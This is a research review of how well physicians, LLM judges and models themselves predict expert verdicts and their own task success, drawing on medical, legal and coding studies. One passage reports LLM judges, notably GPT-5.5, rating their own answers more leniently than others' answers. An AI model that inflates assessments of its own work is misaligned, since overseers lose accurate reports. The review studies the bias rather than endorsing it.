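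Researchers have predicted disagreement more accurately with medical images. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to identify patients whose doctors were likely to disagree about eye damage caused by diabetes. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an AUC of 0.78 for this work. Training a model to predict disagreement directly worked better than training it to diagnose and then using its uncertainty about the diagnosis. The doctors were grading images on a standard scale, and a blurred or borderline image may be a stronger sign of disagreement than anything in the wording of a health conversation.

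A language model's own uncertainty also seems to predict disagreement among physicians poorly. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected descriptions of symptoms, some from HealthBench. Five emergency physicians rated how soon the person in each case needed care, on a scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. They disagreed substantially on 217 of 667 cases.

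Linzmayer and colleagues then put the same question to 12 models, five times each. Pooled answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one level of urgency a majority in 91% of the disputed cases, while the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8%. However, the models were asked for their own opinions and not for a forecast of the physicians' ratings, so a model that gave the same answer five times might still have been able to predict that physicians would disagree with one another.

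*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested whether models can predict disagreement among annotators, though not among physicians. Models trained to reason by being rewarded for checkable answers were better at predicting the label most people would choose than at predicting what proportion would disagree.

### Borderline answers

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on those in between. The share of verdicts that were "met", which the study used as a measure of quality, predicted splits with an AUC of 0.69.

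Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because quality and disagreement are calculated from the same verdicts. Disagreement is impossible when all the verdicts are "met" and unavoidable when half are. When Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated quality without the verdict in question, the share of variation it explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Some of the effect therefore seems real, though they warn that the recalculated measure may still overlap with the outcome.

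The evidence that physicians agree is also stronger for good responses than for bad ones. Physicians split on only 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of verdicts were "met", but on 38.5% of cases in the lowest group, where fewer than half were "met". That group mixes clearly bad responses with nearly acceptable ones, so the claim that physicians agree on the clearly bad ones depends mostly on the curve fitted to the data.

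A forecaster could not use this measure anyway, because it is available only after physicians give their verdicts. But the inverted U shows why predicting a split differs from predicting a rejection. The table gives the chances for two randomly chosen physicians, depending on how many in the profession would mark a criterion as not met.

| Physicians who would say "not met" | Chance that two physicians split | Chance that both say "not met" |
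|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 56.3% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 90.3% |

A model that predicted splits perfectly would give the first and last rows the same low risk, although physicians accept nearly all responses in the first row and reject nearly all in the last. The other two columns can be worked out from the left-hand column, but the chance of a split alone doesn't show whether physicians would mostly accept or mostly reject. The AUCs of 0.58 and 0.485 are therefore little evidence of whether a model can predict rejection, and a high AUC would not have shown that it could.

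### Would fuller cases reduce disagreement?

Missing information was the most useful clue that physicians would disagree. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was reducible if the user had left out facts or phrased something ambiguously, and irreducible if there was no clear medical answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the 8,526 cases from these conversations.

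| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split verdicts | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds are the chance of a split divided by the chance of agreement, so they rise from 0.15 (0.132/0.868) to 0.39 (0.280/0.720). Irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect, although the margin of error allows for odds up to 25% higher. Physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a response should include that caveat, but when a fact is missing, each physician may imagine a different patient.

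Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that supplying the missing information could reduce disagreement, but that most of the variation would remain because these labels explain only 3.4% of it. The possible gain is larger than that figure suggests. If physicians split on cases with reducible uncertainty only as often as on cases with none, the overall rate of splits in this group would fall from about 19% to 13%, a drop of almost a third.

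This is the most the comparison could support, because it assumes that the missing facts caused the whole difference, and the conversations also differed in other ways. Physicians may have graded those with missing facts on different criteria, such as whether the response asked for the facts, which may be harder to judge. Criteria about seeking context had a 30% rate of splits, the highest among the seven groups in HealthBench. A fair test would give physicians the same case with and without the missing fact, which Borgohain and Mariathas did not do.

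Some of the hardest cases in *AcuityBench* show how a missing fact can divide people who understand the problem equally well. GPT-5.4 received the physicians' conflicting ratings for each disputed case, identified the question that divided them and chose a level of urgency. An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 of these cases and judged the model's account of the disagreement accurate in all 20, but chose the same level of urgency in only 10. In one case, someone had been near a bat, and both the physician and GPT-5.4 identified the deciding question as whether the bat could plausibly have touched the person's skin. The physician would have let the person stay at home, while GPT-5.4 recommended the emergency department.

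A definite answer about the bat would probably have settled that case. But if the user didn't know, physicians would still differ in how much risk they accept. More information would do little to resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement, which was about what an AI should tell any user about its limits.

Extra context can also increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked online workers, not physicians, to rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of comments. Context reduced the workers' uncertainty about the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21% and 26% on the two tasks. But when they received context for every item, their disagreement rose by 2% and 4%. Fuller case descriptions are therefore most likely to help where a specific fact is missing and somebody can supply it.

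A model that detects such a gap can reasonably predict that physicians will disagree about the response, but not necessarily that more of them will reject it. The gap might lead some physicians to reject an answer they would all otherwise have accepted, or to accept one they would all otherwise have rejected.

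## How well language models predict experts' verdicts on other models' answers

When a researcher uses an LLM judge in place of a physician, the judge's verdict is a forecast of the physician's. The judge reads a finished answer, often from another model, so the forecast requires knowledge of what the profession accepts but not of the judge's own habits.

Researchers usually prompt the judge to give its own verdict on the answer, not to predict the expert's. A model might predict experts' verdicts better if prompted to, so poor agreement between judges and experts does not prove that the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

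### Answers with something missing

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could identify incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. Such answers count as unfit, but the labels covered only omissions, so some answers may also have contained errors.

The team, at Johns Hopkins University, used two sets of answers.

| | MedExpert | HealthBench |
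|---|---|---|
| Answers | 540, by five models | 1,281, supplied with the benchmark as ideal answers |
| Source of the labels | Clinicians listed omissions and rated their severity | GPT-4.1 checked the answers against clinicians' criteria |
| Incomplete if | An omission was at least moderately harmful | The answer met fewer than 75% of the criteria |
| Share incomplete | 34% | 77% |
| AUC of the judges | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.66 |

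The judges graded the answers in three ways:

- On a three-point scale, they rated whether the answer left out something of great, little or no clinical significance.
- On a five-point scale, they rated how much harm the omissions could do.
- With a checklist, they marked which of the necessary points the answer covered. For MedExpert the judge wrote the checklist itself, and for HealthBench it used the clinicians' criteria.

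Two of the three judges, Llama 3.3 and OpenBioLLM, date from 2024, so their results are out of date. The third, GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, did best. With the five-point scale, its AUC was 0.66 on HealthBench and 0.56 on MedExpert. OpenBioLLM's additional medical training gave it no advantage.

Such judges would save clinicians almost no work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all answers. On MedExpert, they would have to read about 480 of the 540 answers to find 165 of the 184 incomplete ones. They would find about as many by reading a random 90% of the answers.

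DeLucia and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts, which included example answers that clinicians had already assessed and told the judge to search actively for missing information. With these prompts, GPT-5 Mini caught more of the incomplete answers on HealthBench but also flagged many more complete ones. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, the share of flagged answers that were incomplete.

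| GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench, five-point scale | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers flagged | 68% | 84% |
| Complete answers flagged by mistake | about 37% | about 66% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The examples lowered the judge's threshold for calling an answer incomplete. They did not improve AUC, which measures how likely an incomplete answer is to score below a complete one. Llama's AUC on the three-point scale did rise, from 0.53 to 0.63. But without examples, Llama had flagged only 4% of the incomplete answers, so it had given nearly all the answers a passing score and had barely ranked them.

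Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often named different omissions. They fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of these cases, partly agreed in 45.2% and named entirely different omissions in the other 30.2%. For example, one answer advised a pregnant woman on lifting weights. The clinician identified a missing warning about weights that could drop on her abdomen, while the judge identified missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Adding only the advice the judge identified would still have left the answer incomplete for the clinician.

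These percentages combine the results of all three judges, including the weaker ones, and GPT-5 Mini decided whether the reasons matched. But the scoring was lenient in one respect, because a judge counted as fully agreeing if it named what the clinician said was missing, no matter how many other omissions it listed.

The HealthBench results are weaker evidence about clinicians than the MedExpert results because GPT-4.1 produced the labels by deciding whether each answer met criteria that clinicians had written. The problem is worst for the checklist method, where the judges reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. The judges applied the same criteria to the same answers as GPT-4.1, so their high scores mainly show that language models agree with one another. DeLucia and colleagues therefore left these scores out of their main range. On MedExpert, where clinicians supplied the labels and the judges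 had to write their own checklists, the checklist method's AUC was 0.50 or 0.51.

Physicians often disagreed with each other on HealthBench, so a second clinician might not have done very well on MedExpert either. Part of the judges' shortfall may therefore come from noise in the reviewers' verdicts.

### Lenient judges and strict clinicians

A model judge can rank answers well and still pass too many of them. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and gave the shortened conversations to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An appropriate answer would state that information was missing, qualify its advice or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 answers, and two independent clinicians judged 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each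 one.

| Reviewer | Share of the 50 answers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Other clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The clinicians agreed with each other on 74% of the answers (kappa 0.47). The judges' kappas with the clinicians ranged from 0.26 to 0.55.

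Afrasyab also reports how many judges approved each answer.

| Judges who approved | Answers | Approved by the stricter clinician | Approved by the other clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One to three | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| All four | 31 | 23 | 26 |

The stricter clinician rejected 8 of the 31 answers that all four judges approved. But the number of judges who disapproved of an answer did help predict rejection. Calculated from the full counts, its AUC is 0.78 for the stricter clinician's rejections and 0.74 for the other's. Using each clinician's verdict to predict the other's gives an AUC of 0.73 for the stricter clinician's rejections and 0.78 for the other's. So the four judges together ranked the answers about as well as a second clinician would have.

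With 50 answers, each of these AUCs could easily be off by 0.1. The vote count also has five levels, which gives it an advantage over a clinician's yes or no. The test was artificial too. The 50 answers responded to 33 prompts, of which 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. Still, the result is much better than the near-chance AUCs on MedExpert. The judges here were newer and had to look for one specified behaviour rather than anything a clinician might miss.

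A model may also be too lenient towards its own answers. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. Part of this difference arises because GPT-5.5 is more lenient in general. The remaining gap of about 10 points could be chance for GPT-5.5 alone, but the four models together showed a significant tendency to favour their own answers. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models for appropriate answers when it was the only judge, and third when the full panel judged.

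Some LLM judges are stricter than physicians, and others are more lenient. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower, while the largest open models' rates were higher. The lenient judges passed almost every criterion that physicians had marked as met, but they also passed many that physicians had marked as not met.

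A judge can have high overall agreement with experts and still fail to predict their objections. A judge that always answered "met" would have agreed with the physicians 77% of the time, about as often as HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another, but it would never have predicted an objection.

If a language model judge is consistently too lenient or too strict, a researcher can fairly easily correct it by collecting a sample of experts' verdicts and shifting the judge's threshold until it rejects as many answers as the experts do. But if the judge's scores don't separate the answers experts would reject from those they would accept, a new threshold only changes how many answers it rejects.

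### Where judges come close to experts

On some tasks, LLM judges agree with experts about as well as other experts do, or better. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. For each patient, two specialists agreed on a diagnosis from the full record and then scored a language model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, all 2025 models, also scored the language model's diagnoses, and a second human panel scored 30 of them.

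The table shows how closely the jury and the second panel matched the first panel. Rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

| Quality scored | Rank correlation: jury | Rank correlation: second panel | Kappa: jury | Kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
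| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury did better on every measure, but the differences in kappa are small, partly because the jury scored about a point lower than the first panel on average. That reduces kappa, which compares the scores themselves, but not the rank correlation. Bassett and colleagues used the first panel's scores to correct the jury's lower scores.

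The second panel's results are also imprecise, because with only 30 cases and an observed correlation of 0.40, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. The jury and the second panel compared each model's output with the first panel's conclusions, without seeing the patients' records, so the jury did not have to work out which diagnosis the specialists would prefer.

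The hospital's most senior specialists reviewed 20 cases in which the models and the first panel disagreed most, and they saw both sides' diagnoses. When the jury scored everyone against the senior specialists' conclusions, nine of the ten models did better than the first panel. The cases were few and deliberately chosen, but the first panel probably rejected some answers that were better than its own, and a judge that sided with the models on those cases would have been counted as wrong.

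GPT-4.1's close agreement with HealthBench's physicians also supports using LLMs as judges, as does a study from law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had models interview simulated clients and write a legal memo for each. Legal experts had listed the questions a lawyer should ask and the issues the memo should resolve. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the models had asked those questions and resolved those issues, and none judged models from its own company. On 422 of these rubric items, the judges agreed with legal experts 95.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.848.

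Those experts checked individual rubric items and did not decide whether they would use the memo. A memo could satisfy most of the items and still be useless to a lawyer if it missed the item that decided the case.

OpenAI built a grader for its 2025 benchmark GDPval that predicts a broader verdict, which of two pieces of finished work a professional would prefer. The benchmark contains work tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals compared the work without knowing who or what had produced it. The grader agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time, so the grader's margin over chance was roughly three quarters of the professionals' margin.

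GDPval's grader is closer to a forecaster than most LLM judges are, because OpenAI designed it to estimate what people would choose. But an expert can prefer one answer without finding it acceptable, just as a lawyer may prefer one of two contracts and refuse to sign either.

### Written criteria and unwritten ones

One explanation for these mixed results is that models apply written criteria well but are bad at supplying experts' unwritten ones. The legal study offers some support for this. The model judges applied the experts' rubrics almost exactly as lawyers did, but the models that wrote the memos had to work out what mattered on their own. The best of them, GPT-5.5, asked 58% of the questions on the experts' lists and resolved 54% of the issues.

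Writing a memo is harder than marking one, though, so the score does not show how many of the experts' criteria GPT-5.5 could have listed. The models had at most ten exchanges with a client who might be evasive, and GPT-5.5 may have known that an issue mattered but failed to get the facts it needed.

Judges also do well when they have a reference answer. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether models' clinical predictions meant the same thing as the reference answers. Its decisions matched clinicians' labels with a kappa of 0.80.

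Even with a written criterion, models do not always agree with experts. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, with the verdict decided by majority vote. The jury's overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, but it ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion. Agreement was highest on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help and lowest on whether it embellished the user's delusion. A referral is usually easy to find in the text, but deciding whether a reply acknowledges a delusion or embellishes it takes interpretation.

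Judges can also do fairly well without detailed criteria. In *MeditronFO*, the language model Gemma-4-31B chose the better of two answers to a difficult clinical case, or called them equal. Its overall preferences agreed with clinicians' (kappa 0.58). But the comparison included only pairs on which all the clinicians agreed, so it left out the hardest cases.

| Study | What the judge had to decide | Agreement with experts |
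|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a model met an expert's rubric item | Kappa 0.85 |
| *Seeing Is Not Acting* | Whether a prediction matched a reference answer | Kappa 0.80 |
| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* | Whether a reply met written safety criteria | Kappa 0.34 to 0.97 |
| *MeditronFO* | Which of two answers was better overall | Kappa 0.58, where clinicians were unanimous |
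| Afrasyab | Whether an answer handled missing information properly | Kappa 0.26 to 0.55 |
| DeLucia and colleagues, MedExpert | Whether an answer left out anything important | AUC 0.49 to 0.56 |

The order of the table broadly fits the explanation, but the studies used different models, tasks and experts, and an AUC is not directly comparable with a kappa. No study had a judge assess the same answers with and without the experts' criteria and compared both sets of verdicts with experts' own decisions.

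How well a model predicts experts' verdicts may depend more on how much interpretation a criterion requires than on whether anyone wrote the criterion down. Experts also disagree with one another when a criterion requires interpretation. When Gemma-4-31B judged which answer was safer, its kappa with clinicians was 0.31, but the clinicians' agreement with one another was also 0.31. On the other four qualities, such as clarity and contextual fit, the model's kappa was between 0.57 and 0.61. Its weakness on safety may therefore come from noise in the clinicians' judgments rather than from an inability to predict what clinicians want.

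Missing criteria cannot explain some of the errors in the completeness study, because the judge found the omission but underestimated its importance. When judges using the three-point scale wrongly passed an answer, they did not mention the clinician's concern in 77% of cases. With worked examples, that fell to 50%, but the share of cases in which they mentioned the omission and dismissed it rose by 27 percentage points. The most common false alarm was the opposite error, in which judges flagged the omission of content that clinicians considered optional.

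The hard part of predicting rejections is often judging how much each flaw matters. A model judge with a good checklist can detect that the advice for the 86-year-old does not mention falls. To predict that the physician will reject the advice, it also has to rank this omission as more serious than, say, a missing note about salt.

A judge's agreement with experts on one criterion doesn't reliably indicate agreement on another. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) recommend checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. They cite a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. They also cite a 2023 study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some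 of the explanations contained errors. Unlike a judge that only assesses correctness, a model that predicts physicians' verdicts would have to account for this effect.

### Predicting merges without reading the code

Some forecasts of experts' verdicts do not assess the work itself. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) predicted whether projects would merge code from people and AI agents. They used only information available when the contributor opened the pull request, such as the length of the title and description, the number of files and lines changed, the project's popularity and the time of day. They used conventional statistical models, not language models, and did not analyse what the code did.

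The best predictor's AUC was 0.676, but it fell to 0.609 with equal numbers of pull requests from people and agents. The lengths of the description and title were among the most useful features, ahead of most measures of change size. A longer description may help a maintainer understand the change, but it may also be a sign of a more careful contributor.

Pansuriya and colleagues describe acceptance as predictable because their best models reached an F1 score of about 0.96, but predicting a merge every time gave about the same score, since projects had merged about 92% of the pull requests. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that were right with the share of actual merges that the model predicted. The published figures imply that, at its normal threshold, the best model caught only about 4% of the rejections. Its AUC shows that it ranked pull requests better than chance, but a maintainer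 would have to lower the threshold and accept many false alarms to catch most rejections.

Information about the contributor may help more. Earlier work by Dey and Mockus, cited by Pansuriya and colleagues, also used the history of the contributor and the project. Their AUC was 0.94 with all features, but 0.77 without those that could change after the pull request was opened, so much of the apparent success came from information that would not have been available at submission.

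Neither AUC measures how well a model can predict the rejection of correct code, because the researchers did not separate working patches from broken ones. The AUCs are more useful as a baseline. If a language model reads the patch and still predicts merges no better than description length does, there is little evidence that it can judge what maintainers want. Pansuriya and colleagues found cases that a model would need to predict correctly, including small, clearly described changes that maintainers rejected after finding missing tests or code that would be hard to maintain.

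## How well language models predict their own results

A model could use knowledge of the profession and of itself, such as which tasks it tends to get wrong, to predict what experts will say about its answer. Researchers have looked for such self-knowledge since at least 2022. They usually ask a model whether it will pass a reference check, such as an answer key or a test suite, and sometimes ask how it will behave.

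### How to get a probability from a model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested early Anthropic models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their results are now dated, but later studies still build on their methods.

The team showed the model a question and the answer it had proposed, such as "George Washington" for the first US president, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the team could measure the probability of "(A)" directly. Without worked examples, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, the largest model was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers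 came from smaller models.

The team also trained the model to predict, from a question alone, how often it would answer correctly. For the training data, they had it answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. On new trivia questions, its predictions separated those it could answer from those it could not with an AUC of 0.86. Without further training, the AUC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for writing Python code and 0.62 for mathematical word problems.

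The model's forecasts also depended on the information it was given. When asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When it was also given an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, its estimate rose to 78%.

### Overconfident, but better than guessing

Most later studies ask the model to state a percentage. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) did this with Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers told each model not to solve the task yet, warned it that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake, and asked how likely it was to succeed in one attempt. The model attempted the task separately from the forecast. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that the model couldn't solve the task before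 giving its forecast.

Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own results, although the Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their general ability rose.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. They showed the model the result of each contract it accepted before offering the next.

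All the models remained overconfident. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but failure made it much choosier, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its AUC did not improve, meaning it got no better at recognising which tasks it would fail.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used, and gave a new forecast after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures after submitting their work than after their first action. Models that reasoned at length were no better at forecasting than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1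 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now outdated.

### What changes when a model looks for flaws

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder coding tasks. One agent wrote a patch, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that it would pass the tests. The estimating agent could read the project's code but not run it. It made its estimate before the work began, after reading the finished patch, or after reading the patch with instructions to search for bugs. Some of the estimates below are calculated from the published gaps between estimated and actual success.

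| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

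With 100 tasks, these AUCs are imprecise, and GPT's 0.62 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. Still, reading the patch did not noticeably help any of the models. One agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the fix depended on a technical name that would be hard to find. The estimate made after seeing a plausible patch was 82%, but the patch failed.

The search for bugs sometimes found the fault in a patch. One patch that failed had added a missing field to a library catalogue's search. An ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success. The agent that searched for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

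Instructing the models to look for flaws lowered every model's average estimate, but not always because the model had found real faults. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so the instruction only made it more pessimistic. A simple statistical rescaling of its original estimates would have calibrated them better. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. This suggests that these two models did find some real faults, although the difference between working and failing patches was not statistically significant for either model.

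Claude's growing doubt as it worked also didn't predict failure. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell about as much on tasks Claude went on to solve as on those it failed.

In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher, so the models did not simply favour their own work. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches had succeeded more often across the 100 tasks.

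### Figures from October 2026

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three newer models with downloadable weights to forecast their success at tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. It gave them only the task description. The models were GLM-5.2, which is large, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device.

The table includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The last column shows roughly what each model would have scored by stating its true average success rate every time.

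| Model | Overestimate, easier benchmark | Overestimate, harder benchmark | Brier score, easier benchmark | Brier score for stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

GLM-5.2 was much less overconfident than the small models, but its forecasts still scored slightly worse than if it had predicted its average result every time. That alternative is only possible once someone has measured the average. Suvarna and colleagues tested no closed models, so the figures do not show how overconfident the strongest current models are.

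On one task involving login tokens, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded in 29 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded in one. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts therefore sometimes reflected its limits, but its forecast on the login task may have reflected only how easy the task looked.

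### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model can predict its own success by estimating how hard a task is in general. To test whether its predictions also draw on knowledge about itself that other models lack, researchers give a second model the same information and ask it to predict the first model's results. If the second model predicts them equally well, the first model's predictions are not evidence of such knowledge.

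In an early comparison, Kadavath and colleagues took two similar models trained on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's forecasts of its own success were about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could, so the forecasts contained a little information specific to that model.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a larger advantage for self-prediction. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own responses, such as the second character of the text they would write. They then trained other models to predict the same properties from examples of the first model's responses. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4%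 of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

The advantage did not extend to behaviour that matters more for expert reviews. The models predicted the length of their own responses, and the sentiment of film reviews they would write, no better than if they had always guessed the most common result. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when challenged, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The models date from 2024, and they predicted themselves poorly before training.

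Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, disputed the interpretation. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself better without introspecting. They therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from its similarity to itself. Unlike Binder and colleagues, however, they did not train the models to predict themselves, so their result does not rule out that such training can produce self-knowledge.

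Two other studies point in opposite directions:

- In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether each other's answers and their own were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen might simply have known more of the answers, but the researchers still found little sign of self-knowledge when they hid the answers from both models.
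- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour. Explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. A model may have an advantage in explaining its answer because it can see its own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in models that do not reason at length.

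The results are compatible, because a model could give a useful explanation of an answer and still be poor at judging whether that answer is right.

### Self-modelling and generic self-descriptions

Newer studies cover more kinds of behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) presents a benchmark with nine kinds of question, including how likely the model is to answer correctly, whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, and how often a given feature would appear in its output. The researchers run the model several times to find the true answer to each question.

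They report a skill score, which measures how much the model improves on a trivial predictor that knows only the overall frequencies. If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but has a skill score of 0. The score can be at most 1, and a negative score means the model did worse than the trivial predictor.

Current models had some skill at predicting their own results, but it varied by task, and more capable models were not always better at it. GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a misleading statement to a simple maths problem would not change its answer, but its answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a certain task would use at least one function from a given list, but only one of its five attempts did. A model that misjudges its own coding habits this badly would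 struggle to predict a maintainer's complaint about them before writing the code.

Zeng and colleagues found that training improved these predictions but found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did in one comparison, while another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) compared models' self-reports with predictions about AI in general. It covered nine evaluations of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 predicted how often they would show each behaviour in different situations, and the researchers calculated how well these predictions correlated with the measured rates.

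| What the forecaster saw | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Outside forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10, from other models' reports about themselves |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28, from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35, from other models' predictions about themselves |

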